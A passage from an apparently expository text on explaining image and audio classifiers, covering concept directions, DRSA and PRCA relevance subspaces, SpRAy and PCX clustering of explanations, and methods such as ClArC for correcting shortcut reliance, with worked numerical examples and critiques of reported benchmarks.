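where t is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others. The result points along the difference between the average activations of the two groups. They tested it by inserting artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recording how the activations changed. The estimated patterns lay closer to this true direction than classifier weights did, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three datasets. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so they remain the better choice for detection.

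Pahde and colleagues also examined the effect on TCAV, using computer-generated birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a beak or a wing, and all other parts were random, so a model could only succeed by using the defining part. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the TCAV scores were as far from 0.5 as possible with patterns as directions, but closer to 0.5 with filters. For ResNet18, every kind of direction reached the maximum distance. Distance from 0.5 ignores the sign of the response, so a direction with a consistently wrong sign would also reach the maximum.

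The difference matters for repairing a model. Pahde and colleagues trained a VGG16 model that relied on the timestamp to recognise melanoma, then fine-tuned it to respond less along the timestamp's direction. The share of LRP relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to between 54% and 60% with filter directions, and to 26% with the pattern direction. The other two models hardly changed with any of these directions.

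Distractors also affect ordinary LRP scores. Suppose a single linear neuron has the filter (1, −1) as its weights. For the input (2, 1), it returns 1, which LRP-0 divides into 2 and −1. The stripes alone would give 1 and 0. The light adds 1 and −1, which cancel in the sum but not in the heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noise in LRP-0 heatmaps to such contributions. In terms of deep Taylor decomposition, LRP-0 uses zero as the root point and so treats the whole input as signal. Their alternative, PatternAttribution, learns from data which part of the input to treat as the distractor and uses that part as the root. In VGG16, they found that learned directions captured more of the information in a neuron's input than its weights did, which suggests that distractors are common in trained networks. The −1 is still useful to a reader who wants to know how the neuron works, because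 it shows that the neuron uses a₂.

Estimated patterns also have a weakness when concepts occur together. Suppose the striped images in the dataset are, on average, one unit brighter than the others. The average difference between the two groups is then (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The output changes at a rate of 2 · 4 + 1 · 1 = 9 along this vector, and the filter (1, −1) still gives one unit of stripes for a = (2, 1). Stripes would therefore get credit for the entire output of 9, including the 5 that comes from the light.

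## Splitting a prediction into several sub-strategies

Methods that use labels, example images or clustering fix the concept directions before measuring relevance. Chormai and colleagues instead search for subspaces by their relevance to one class. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), the simpler of their two methods, finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. For "basketball", that subspace could combine evidence from the ball, the outfits and the faces. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole activation space into K subspaces, with the aim of making each relevant to different data. DRSA produced the four basketball heatmaps at the start.

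### Rewarding subspaces that specialise

Maximising the total relevance of all K subspaces would achieve nothing, because conservation gives the same total for every orthogonal matrix U. DRSA needs a score that depends on how the relevance is distributed. For each activation vector a_n, with context vector c_n, it first keeps the positive part of each subspace's relevance:

R⁺_kn = max(0, (U_kᵀ a_n)ᵀ (U_kᵀ c_n))

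It then combines these values with power means. The power mean of m numbers is

M_p(x₁, …, x_m) = [ (x₁^p + … + x_m^p) / m ]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = 2 large values count for more, so the mean acts as a soft maximum, and with p = 0.5 small values pull it down, so it acts as a soft minimum. DRSA takes the soft maximum over the data for each subspace and then the soft minimum over the subspaces:

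maximise M_0.5 over k of [ M₂ over n of R⁺_kn ], subject to UᵀU = I

Take two images with one activation vector each, a total relevance of 4 per image, and two subspaces.

| First subspace, images 1 and 2 | Second subspace, images 1 and 2 | Soft maximum of each subspace | DRSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.83 and 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 4 and 0 | 1 |

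The soft maximum scores the first row above the second because one high value raises a subspace's score more than two middling ones. The soft minimum penalises the third row, where one subspace has all the relevance. An ordinary average over the subspaces would have given the third row a score of 2.

The small network shows how this differs from PRCA. Suppose the dataset contains two inputs, (2, 1) with context vector (4, 1) and (1, 3) with context vector (2, 2). Their outputs are 9 and 8.

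| Pair of directions | Relevances at (2, 1) | Relevances at (1, 3) | DRSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two neurons | 8 and 1 | 2 and 6 | 5.04 |
| Sum and difference | 7.5 and 1.5 | 8 and 0 | 3.64 |
| PRCA's direction and its perpendicular | 8.2 and 0.8 | 7.5 and 0.5 | 3.29 |
| DRSA's directions | 7.1 and 1.9 | 1.1 and 6.9 | 5.09 |

PRCA finds a direction close to the sum, which captures most of the relevance of both inputs. DRSA's directions stay within about seven degrees of the neurons, because each neuron accounts for most of a different prediction.

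Because the score drops the negative part, DRSA can raise it by choosing subspaces that contradict each other. If the two subspaces received 6 and −2 on the first image and −2 and 6 on the second, each image's total would still be 4, but the score would rise from 2.83 to 4.24. The angle between a and c limits how negative a subspace's relevance can become, but it can still be negative in real networks. In one VGG16 model, the subspace that PRCA found had an average relevance of 13.63 at the pixels, compared with 11.47 for the whole layer, so the remaining dimensions must have counted against the class on balance.

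*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) extends PRCA to train small models from large ones. It handles negative values differently, by regularising the objective so that it cannot become negative. It also reports that the leading directions of the original PRCA tend to favour classes with large margins, those the model already separates well from the others.

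### How the search runs

PRCA has an exact solution, which a standard eigenvalue solver can compute. DRSA has none, and its objective is non-convex, which means that a search can get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. Chormai and colleagues start from a random orthogonal matrix and alternate two steps. The first moves U a little way in the direction that raises the score. This usually leaves the columns no longer perpendicular, so the second step replaces U with the nearest orthogonal matrix:

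U ← U(UᵀU)^(−1/2)

They repeat this 5,000 times from each of three random starts and keep the result with the highest score.

The data for each class are 10,000 pairs of activation and context vectors, taken from 20 random positions in each of 500 training images. Chormai and colleagues first rescale all the activation vectors by one constant and all the context vectors by another, which they found stabilised the search. This multiplies every relevance by the same number, so it does not change which U is best. On one graphics card, the three runs took about 10 minutes for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536. The user chooses the layer, the number of subspaces K and the dimension of each subspace.

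To illustrate the result, Chormai and colleagues draw 1,000 random sets of images from the class and show the set with the highest DRSA score. They chose the basketball photograph this way, so all four subspaces are strongly expressed in it. A typical photograph from the class may divide less cleanly among them.

### The relation to independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as the voices in recordings from several microphones, by looking for components that are statistically independent. Chormai and colleagues prove that DRSA reduces to a version of ICA if four conditions hold:

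- the context vector equals the activation vector;
- the activations are "whitened", so that they have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with each other;
- every subspace has one dimension;
- the power mean over subspaces uses p = 2 instead of 0.5.

The relevance of a direction u is then (u · a)², and maximising the DRSA score means maximising the average of (u · a)⁴, summed over all directions. ICA often maximises kurtosis, E[Y⁴] − 3(E[Y²])², which is high for a signal that is usually near zero and occasionally very large. Whitening fixes E[Y²] at 1, so only the first term can change, and maximising kurtosis becomes the same problem as maximising the DRSA score.

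None of the four conditions holds in the VGG16 experiments. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their mean is not zero, and each subspace has 128 dimensions. The proof shows where the objective comes from, but ICA's guarantees of recovering the original signals don't apply to DRSA. The proof also explains why DRSA uses a soft minimum. Whitening gives all directions equal variance before ICA starts, but DRSA skips this step and needs another way to stop one subspace from taking most of the relevance.

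### Patch-flipping with several heatmaps

Patch-flipping removes image patches from most to least relevant and records how fast the network's output falls, so a lower area under the curve is better. Chormai and colleagues extended it to several heatmaps by removing the most relevant remaining patches from every heatmap at each step. If four heatmaps each rank a different patch first, the first step removes four patches, but it removes only one if they all rank the same patch first. A set of heatmaps therefore does well if the heatmaps highlight different parts of the image and the network uses the evidence in each part.

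The benchmark used K = 4. It tested VGG16 and NFNet-F0, a more recent image classifier, on 50 ImageNet classes, and ResNet18 on seven scene classes. VGG16-TV is the TorchVision library's version of VGG16. The table compares DRSA against random subspaces, the labelled concepts of NetDissect and IBD, and DSA, a variant of DRSA that uses the activation vector instead of the context vector during the search.

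| | VGG16-TV, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heatmap (K = 1) | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | 3.30 | – | – |
| IBD | – | – | – | 2.57 |
| DSA | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.20 | ±0.25 | ±0.08 | ±0.40 |

The ordinary heatmap is a poor baseline for judging DRSA. On VGG16-TV with LRP, using four random subspaces improved the score from 5.97 to 4.07 (lower is better), although they don't represent anything in particular. Much of that improvement probably comes from the number of heatmaps, since four can remove up to four times as many patches per step as one. DSA scored 0.87 lower than random subspaces, and adding the context vector lowered the score by another 0.39. About two thirds of DRSA's advantage over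 random subspaces came from structure in the activations alone, and a third from the model's response. On NFNet-F0, all of the advantage came from the activations.

On ResNet18, DRSA's lead of 0.24 over DSA is smaller than the largest error bar. A paired comparison might have been more decisive, because all methods used the same images and a class that is hard for one method is likely to be hard for the others. With only seven classes, the result remains weak. The Shapley scores are less certain than the LRP scores because they are based on 10 validation images per class.

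NetDissect did worse than random subspaces when relevance was computed with Shapley values, both here and on a second VGG16 model. It does not produce exactly four concepts, so Chormai and colleagues ranked its concepts by relevance per channel. The top four would usually cover only a fraction of the layer's 512 channels, whereas the four DRSA subspaces cover the whole layer. The comparison therefore reflects this difference in coverage as well as the choice between labels and relevance.

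Chormai and colleagues also compared DRSA with DSA at three depths of VGG16, using 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces. DRSA did better in most settings.

### Heatmaps that differ in place

Two further measures look at the heatmaps directly, without removing anything from the image. With R_pk for the relevance of pixel p through concept k, they are

separability = Σ_p max_k R_pk − max_k Σ_p R_pk

peakness = Σ_k max_p R_pk

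each averaged over images. Separability takes the highest score at every pixel, adds these up, and subtracts the total of the strongest single heatmap. It is zero if one heatmap has the highest score everywhere. Peakness adds up the highest pixel score of each heatmap, and is high if every heatmap has a strong focus somewhere.

On VGG16-TV with LRP, separability was 7.24 for DRSA, 5.03 for DSA and 2.16 for random subspaces. The three methods ranked in the same order on peakness, and on both measures for every other combination of model and attribution method. On NFNet-F0, DRSA's heatmaps overlapped less than DSA's, with a separability of 1.94 compared with 1.13, but the output fell equally fast for both in patch-flipping.

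These measures can miss a split between different computations on the same inputs, as the small network shows. At (2, 1), the heatmap through h₁ is (4, −1) and the heatmap through h₂ is (4, 2). The highest scores at the two inputs are 4 and 2, which add up to 6. The stronger heatmap also totals 6, so the separability is 6 − 6 = 0, even though h₁ weighs a₁ against a₂ and h₂ adds them. Similarly, the orange colour and round outline of a basketball in a photograph could be two separate reasons for the prediction, and a perfect split between them would also score close to zero.

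Chormai and colleagues focus on convolutional networks and base this choice on the stated assumption that the meaningful patterns in an image are spatially separate. The search also favours such patterns because it pools over positions. At any one position, its objective increases most when a single subspace takes all the relevance, as in the first row of the (4, 0) and (0, 4) example. Separability therefore measures something close to what DRSA optimises, so high values are stronger evidence that the search worked than that the subspaces are different concepts.

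Separability also has the flaw of giving contradictory subspaces higher scores. For two pixels, the heatmaps (4, 0) and (0, 4) have a separability of 4. The heatmaps (6, −2) and (−2, 6) add up to the same ordinary heatmap, but their separability is 8.

Splitting heatmaps with DRSA improved patch-flipping results most for "zebra" among the 50 ImageNet classes, followed by "drilling platform" and "steam locomotive". Chormai and colleagues describe the evidence for a zebra in one place as its shape, texture and surroundings, but elsewhere they name the four sub-strategies as the body, the legs, the top part of the body, and other features. The second description fits heatmaps that differ by location. A zebra's legs and body are both striped, so the network may detect the same texture in two places.

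### The number of subspaces, and their angles

DRSA returns as many sub-strategies as the user asks for, so four heatmaps for a class are not evidence that the network uses four strategies to predict it. Suppose that the network predicts a class from a single concept, and that every image has a = c = (2, 0). If each of the two neurons is its own subspace, the first gets a relevance of 4 on every image and the second gets 0, for a score of 1. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives each a relevance of 2 on every image, and the score rises to 2. DRSA would therefore split the one concept equally between two subspaces.

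The score cannot be used to choose K either, because it can fall as K grows even when the sub-strategies are separated equally well. If each image has its own sub-strategy with a relevance of 4, the best score without negative relevances is 4 for one image and one subspace, 2.83 for two of each, and 2 for four of each. Putting both images of the K = 2 example into one subspace would also score 4, more than separating them correctly. Patch-flipping tends to favor a larger K, because additional heatmaps select additional patches to flip. Users have to try several values of K and look at the heatmaps.

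A different random start may lead to different subspaces. Keeping the best of three runs guards against a poor solution, but another solution could score about as well and divide the evidence differently.

The subspaces must also be perpendicular, but the network's concepts may not be. In the stripes and light example, stripes correspond to (1, 0) and light to (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Suppose one image contains only stripes and another contains only light. Their outputs are 4 and 5, and we can use the gradient (4, 1) as the context vector for both. The perpendicular directions with the highest DRSA score are about (0.90, −0.44) for stripes and (0.44, 0.90) for light. Even with these directions, 29% of each image's output is assigned to the concept that the image doesn't contain. Larger subspaces in a layer with hundreds of dimensions leave more room to separate concepts, but two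 concepts that share a direction will still share relevance.

### Sounds that overlap

Audio is a harder case than photographs because several instruments can sound at once and in the same range of pitch. In *Disentangled Explanations for Neural Network Predictions on Audio Data*, Harck (2024) applied DRSA to networks that classify sounds from spectrograms, which are images with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Harck also used the heatmaps to filter the spectrograms and turned the results back into sound, so that people can hear each component of an explanation. Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon, who helped develop DRSA, supervised this master's thesis, so it is not an independent replication.

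In his first experiment, he generated one-second clips in two classes, each with four characteristic sounds, so he knew which sounds DRSA should separate. Each clip combined up to four of these sounds with five random sounds and noise. A small convolutional network classified the clips with 99.9% accuracy. For the first class, DRSA with K = 4 found one subspace for each of three characteristic sounds. The fourth, a high-pitched tone, ended up in the same subspace as a pulsing bass. The remaining subspace seemed to respond to combinations of the first three sounds.

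Harck suggests that the network relied less on the high tone, which received the least relevance in the ordinary heatmap and resembled the random sounds. If so, DRSA may have described the network correctly. The experiment controls which sounds are in the data but not which ones the network uses, so it cannot show whether DRSA failed or the network never learned the fourth sound as a distinct concept. In either case, setting K to the number of sounds did not give one subspace per sound.

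In the second experiment, the network classified three-second music snippets into ten genres with 82.5% accuracy. In hip-hop, one subspace captured vocals and another the drums, but the other two both highlighted the kick drum, and Harck could not tell them apart. This would be expected if K were too large for the class. In jazz, he heard the main melody in one subspace, the low notes in another and high-pitched sounds such as cymbals in a third, but found the fourth hard to interpret.

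Many genres had a subspace for low sounds, so DRSA might merely have been cutting every spectrogram into bands of low, middle and high frequencies. To test this, Harck split each genre's heatmaps with the subspaces of all ten genres. Each genre did best in patch-flipping with its own subspaces, so the subspaces do not simply divide every genre into the same bands. For rock, however, no set of subspaces improved much on the ordinary heatmap, and the blues subspaces did almost as well as rock's own. Harck connects this with known labelling errors in the dataset, whose rock class includes blues and country tracks.

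The average patch-flipping scores favour DRSA much less clearly than they did for images:

| Convolutional layer | Random subspaces | DSA | DRSA | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.747 | 0.709 | 0.696 | ±0.099 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 0.613 | 0.599 | ±0.092 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.583 | ±0.079 |
| 4 | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.537 | ±0.066 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.523 | 0.534 | ±0.062 |

DRSA was never more than 0.014 ahead of DSA, and in the last layer it fell behind DSA and was almost level with random subspaces. Harck found this surprising because the DRSA heatmaps had looked much more distinct than the random ones in the synthetic experiment. He suggests that random heatmaps may differ from each other only in small details, but enough to select different patches. The test then removes many patches at each step and gives the random heatmaps a good score, even though none of them corresponds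 to a sound that a listener could name.

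## Finding decision strategies across a dataset

An explanation of one prediction does not show how often a model uses the same strategy. If a heatmap for a photograph of a horse highlights a copyright tag, the model may rely on the tag for two images or for two hundred. The next ten heatmaps may look fine only because those photographs have no tag. Researchers call the use of such an accidental cue to reach correct predictions a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to unrelated signals. Test accuracy does not reveal these strategies if the test images also contain the cue.

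One way to find a model's decision strategies is to explain many predictions and look for groups among the explanations. The groups depend on whether one records, for each image, the pixel heatmap, the relevance of each channel, or the relevance of a few subspaces.

### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, clusters the heatmaps themselves. It computes an LRP heatmap h_i for every image, often shrinks it, and measures the similarity of each pair, for example with

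s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Similarities between heatmaps that are not near neighbours become zero. SpRAy then puts the similarities in a matrix S and their row sums on the diagonal of a matrix D, and computes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of

L = I − D⁻¹S

If the images fall into groups with no similarity between one group and another, each of these eigenvectors has the same value for every image in a group. The eigenvectors therefore serve as coordinates that place similar heatmaps close together, and an ordinary clustering algorithm can find the groups.

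Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used a dataset of handwritten digits in which they coloured half of the zeros red and left all other digits white. SpRAy divided the zeros into two clusters, one in which the model had used the colour and one in which it had used the shape.

Pixel heatmaps are hard to cluster when the same cue appears in different places. For example, a watermark might contribute 5 to the output from the first pixel of one four-pixel image and from the last pixel of another. The Euclidean distance between the heatmaps (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5) is about 7.1, but each is only 5 from a heatmap of zeros, so both watermarked images are closer to an image with no evidence than to each other. Shrinking the heatmaps helps with small shifts, and one can also run SpRAy on relevance from a deeper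 layer. But SpRAy still assigns each image to one cluster, even if the prediction combined several strategies.

Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy under difficult conditions, checking whether it could identify the images with a known accidental cue. They used nine datasets made from five image collections. In one collection, the opacity of a watermark correlated with whether a person was smiling. In another, the colour cast of a tissue image showed which hospital it came from and correlated with the diagnosis. Most datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the rarest combination of class and cue had ten.

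SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets. The labels were almost perfect when the cue was the brightness of the background behind a small square. When the cue was a watermark, SpRAy marked 30 non-smiling faces as having an opaque one, but only 20% of them did. It gave no usable labels when the class was blond hair and the cue was the person's gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same labels.

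In some of these failures, SpRAy may have found other features that the models used. It grouped the faces in the hair dataset by background colour, and in one of the tissue datasets it picked out images with a black bar across part of the picture, all of which showed healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender had no labels for either feature and did not investigate them. The low accuracy therefore shows that SpRAy often missed the intended cue, but it doesn't show that the clusters were meaningless.

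The choice of layer mattered most, and a user who doesn't know the cue cannot know which layer will show it. For the squares, a layer in the middle of the network separated bright from dark backgrounds better than the second-to-last layer did. For the faces, tissue and egg follicles (the fifth collection), the last few layers usually worked best.

### Clustering concept relevance

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) describes each prediction by concepts instead of pixels. It runs LRP back to a convolutional layer and sums each channel's relevance over all positions, which gives one number per channel. The two watermarked images from the four-pixel example would then have the same score for a watermark channel, wherever the watermark was.

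In the small network, we can treat the two hidden neurons as channels. The input (2, 1) has the relevance vector (3, 6) and the input (1, 3) has (0, 8), so only the first prediction uses h₁. The input (4, 2) has the vector (6, 12), which is the same mix of concepts as for (2, 1) at twice the strength. A clustering algorithm may separate these two predictions, even though they use the same strategy, unless we rescale the vectors first.

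PCX fits a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors of all training images. This model represents the data as several clouds of points, each with its own centre and spread. PCX treats each cloud as a strategy and its centre as the strategy's prototype. To check a new prediction, PCX compares its vector with the nearest prototype, channel by channel, and labels the prediction an outlier if the two differ too much.

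Heydari and colleagues applied PCX to a model that detects cars in drone images of floods, and asked for four clusters. Two contained white and dark passenger cars, the third contained red ambulances, and the fourth contained various blurry cars. The fourth made up 11% of the training examples, and its relevance vector pointed in almost the opposite direction to the average for all cars, with a cosine similarity of −0.98. Heydari and colleagues see this as a sign of poor data and suggest warning users when a new detection falls in that cluster.

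PCX returned four strategies because the researchers set the number to four, just as DRSA returns as many subspaces as the user requests. Their choice of layer may also have influenced the result. They used the network's stem, its earliest stage, where channels usually respond to simple features such as colours and edges. A later layer might have divided the cars by type or viewing angle.

In one validation image, the model mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because the channel for "white vehicle side windows" had far more relevance than in the nearest prototype. The warning is useful, but one example doesn't show how many errors PCX would catch or how many correct detections it would flag.

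PCX also depends on the propagation rules below the output. PIDNet, the flood-outlining model in the same study, multiplies some signals by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, reasoning that the signal's relevance already reflects the gate's effect. A channel that influences the output only through such a gate therefore has zero relevance, so no PCX cluster can show that the model depends on it.

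### Evidence outside the object

PCX adds up relevance over positions, so its results don't depend on where a watermark is, but they also don't show whether a concept's evidence lies on the object or in the background. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) measure this separately for models that outline or locate objects, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*.

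Ordinary heatmaps are not very informative for these models because they often look much like the outline the model has already drawn. Dreyer and colleagues therefore use CRP to make a heatmap for each channel. For object detection, they start from the class score of one bounding box, the rectangle the model places around an object. For outlining, they start from every pixel the model assigned to the class and give each the same relevance, 1.

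They then compute a context score for each channel, which is the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object:

C = average over images of (positive relevance outside the object / all positive relevance)

A channel with a relevance of 3 on the object and 1 around it has a context score of 0.25. A channel's score can differ from class to class. For example, one channel responded to wavy textures, which appear in the blankets on a bed and the feathers of a bird, but also in the water around a boat.

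To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with noise or flat colours and recorded how much each channel's relevance changed. Across four models, the correlation between this change and the context score ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. Scores from activation maps correlated almost as well, at 0.50 to 0.71, but they were much too high, with a typical error of 0.40 compared with 0.17. For example, a channel for giraffe skin activates on every giraffe in the picture, so when one giraffe is being explained, the others count as background.

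Dreyer and colleagues used the scores to find that a detector treated dogs as evidence for frisbees. When they painted the dog out of one photograph, the model no longer detected the frisbee. When they switched off the dog channels instead, the frisbee logit fell by about 6% in images with a dog and hardly changed in images without one. This average effect was modest, but it could be enough to lose a detection already close to the threshold.

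They found a similar dependence between people and surfboards. Switching off the person channels reduced the surfboard score more than switching off the surfboard channels reduced the person score. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Unlike a copyright tag, a person is a sensible clue to a surfboard. Whether this counts as a flaw depends on whether the model will have to find surfboards without people.

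### The carton study

DRSA gives each image a relevance score for every subspace instead of placing the image in one cluster, so an image can score high on two strategies at once. To find out what a subspace stands for within a class, one can look at the class's highest-scoring images and their heatmaps.

Chormai and colleagues tried this on a known flaw in VGG16, which uses watermarks in Chinese characters (Hanzi) as evidence for the class "carton". They ran DRSA with four subspaces and inspected training images, because these are more likely to contain the cause of the flaw. Only the heatmap for the fourth subspace, S4, clearly highlighted the watermark in images where it was prominent.

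They then tested how well the relevance of S4 separated images affected by the watermark from the rest. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen affected image scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so guessing gives 0.5. S4 reached 0.909, while SpRAy with four clusters reached 0.842 using the cluster that separated the images best. Chormai and colleagues expect a larger gap when a cue appears in varying places, for the reason shown in the four-pixel example. The comparison covers only one class and one cue, and 0.842 is a fairly good result for SpRAy.

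### Removing the watermark's influence

Once a user has identified S4 as the watermark subspace, its relevance can be subtracted from the logit for "carton". Chormai and colleagues found that S4 also contained other contributions, especially negative ones. They therefore subtract only the amount by which an image's score exceeds the average for the class's training images:

corrected logit = logit − max(0, R₄ − average R₄)

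If the average is 2, the correction lowers the carton logit by 3 for an image with R₄ = 5 and leaves it unchanged for an image with R₄ = −1. Subtracting R₄ itself would have raised the second image's logit by 1. However, some training images contain the watermark, so the average includes part of the watermark's effect, and the correction doesn't remove that part.

The test used "carton" and the four classes that VGG16 most often confuses with it: "crate", "envelope", "packet" and "safe". Adding a Hanzi watermark to 25% of the images from those four classes lowered VGG16's accuracy from about 82% to about 76%, because it misclassified many of the watermarked images as cartons. The correction raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, more than half of the loss. Removing the excess relevance of any of the other three subspaces helped less.

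Retraining the network's last layer on images with artificial watermarks raised accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 3.6 points for the DRSA correction. This difference is small. The test used 250 ImageNet validation images, 50 from each of five classes, so the gains amount to twelve and nine images. Unlike retraining, the DRSA correction doesn't require anyone to create watermarked images or choose how many to use, and it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

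Another option is to switch off the part of the network that detects the watermark. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on another version of VGG16, using a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. They found the channels with the most relevance in the watermark's region and switched off the top 20 one after another. The network could still recognise the safe from other features, so the watermark had contributed to the prediction but was not essential to it.

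They then searched the dataset for the classes in which one of these channels, number 361, had the highest relevance. Images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, often so faint that they were easy to overlook. But for "puma" the channel responded to the animal's whiskers, and for "spider web" to the web itself, so deleting it could remove valid evidence for these two classes. Achtibat and colleagues didn't measure the damage, but they recommend correcting each class separately. Subtracting relevance from the carton logit does this, because the logits for all other classes stay the same. However, someone must then find and correct the other affected classes too.

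Subtracting a concept's relevance also differs from removing the concept from the activations. For the input a = (1, 3) to the small network, the context vector is c = (2, 2), so the difference direction has zero relevance and there is nothing to subtract. But removing that direction from the input switches h₁ on and raises the output from 8 to 10.

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) does change the activations. If v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the cue, and z is the average activation vector of images without the cue, P-ClArC replaces a with

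a′ = a − v(v · (a − z))

Every image then has the average amount of the cue found in clean images. This applies to all classes, so it could cause the same problem as deleting channel 361. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) instead trains the network further with a penalty on (v · ∇y)², the square of the sensitivity that TCAV measures. The user can restrict this penalty to certain classes.

### How correction methods compare

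Delzer and Bender compared both ClArC methods with three others. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a balanced set of images, and Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it handles worst. A group is all the images with the same class and the same value of the cue. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses a generative model to alter images until the classifier changes its decision. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the class has really changed. If only the cue has changed, the altered image joins the training set under its original class.

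For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 classifier that relied on the cue and applied every method to it. They scored the results by averaging the accuracy over the four groups, so that rare groups counted as much as common ones. The table gives the mean of these scores over several datasets.

| Method | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Five datasets, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
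| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (needs no labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | – |

The methods that build on explanations did best on average. CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, but it uses altered images rather than relevance. The two ClArC methods use concept directions, and they use relevance only when SpRAy supplies the labels for computing those directions. With SpRAy labels, their average fell by about three points, counting only the five datasets where SpRAy worked. The comparison did not include DRSA.

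Single results are unreliable. On the follicle images, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with true labels but only 68.8% with SpRAy labels, and the second figure is worse than no correction. On one version of the squares, accuracy rose from 79.6% with true labels to 86.8% with SpRAy labels, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Delzer and Bender chose the final models by their accuracy on validation sets that usually had only two images from each of the rarest groups, so luck could easily decide which model they picked.

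Two features of the study favoured CFKD. A classifier trained on balanced data replaced the human teacher, so CFKD had knowledge that the other methods lacked. DFR works best with fresh images, but here it had to reuse images the classifier had already been trained on. Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD.

### Matching concepts to classes

The carton study looked for a flaw in one class. Chormai and colleagues also used DRSA to compare the strategies a model uses to recognize six classes of butterfly: admiral, ringlet, monarch, cabbage, sulphur and lycaenid. They chose NFNet-F0, the most accurate of their ImageNet models, because they wanted to learn about the butterflies from the model. They pooled 125 training images from each class before extracting eight subspaces, so all six classes share the same subspaces.

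Next, they needed a rule for deciding whether a subspace belongs to a class. A class average could hide a match, because a pattern on the upper side of the wings appears only in photographs that show that side. They therefore compared quantiles. Subspace k matches a class if

Q₀.₇₅[R_k | class] > Q₀.₈₅[R_k]

The left side is the score that a quarter of the class's images exceed, and the right side is the score that 15% of all butterfly images exceed. A subspace therefore matches a class if more than a quarter of the class's images exceed the score that only 15% of all butterfly images exceed.

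Of the 48 possible pairs of class and subspace, ten passed. Six subspaces matched one class each, and the other two matched two each. S1, which responded to yellow surfaces, matched ringlet and sulphur. S4, which responded to white dots, matched monarch and admiral. Monarchs have these dots on their wings and body, and admirals have them on their wings. Monarch also matched S5, which responded to its orange and black texture, and admiral matched S7, which responded to its orange pattern. The model therefore seems to recognise a monarch by its white dots and its orange and black wings. The number of matches per class ranged from one for sulphur to three for cabbage.

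The rule limits how many classes can share a concept. With six classes of equal size, the top 15% of all images contain as many images as 90% of one class. At most three classes can therefore have more than a quarter of their images in that group, and a pattern that the model used equally for all six would match none. Each image's relevance is also computed for its own class, so the scores measure contributions to different logits. If the logits for one class are generally higher, that class can pass more easily without depending more on the concept. The count of ten also depends on the chosen thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85.

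### A test with error control

The butterfly rule does not limit how often a match could arise by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces a method that does, called CUTTIE, and applies it to a network that predicts how accessible a stretch of zebrafish DNA is to regulatory proteins in each of 12 cell types. The concepts are motifs, short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. People can often recognise stripes or buttons in a heatmap, but recognising a motif takes further analysis, so it helps to know in advance which channels are worth analysing.

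CUTTIE computes the CRP relevance of every channel for every cell type, then subtracts each channel's average over the cell types, leaving only the differences between them. On one set of data, it groups channels with correlated relevance into a tree, from the whole layer down to single channels. On a separate set, it tests the groups, starting at the top of the tree. For each group, it predicts both the measured accessibility and the group's relevance from the relevance of all other channels in the layer. If the errors of the two predictions are correlated, the group carries information about the cell types that the other channels lack.

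The test becomes stricter as the groups become smaller. In a layer of M channels, a group C passes if its p-value satisfies

p · M / |C| ≤ α

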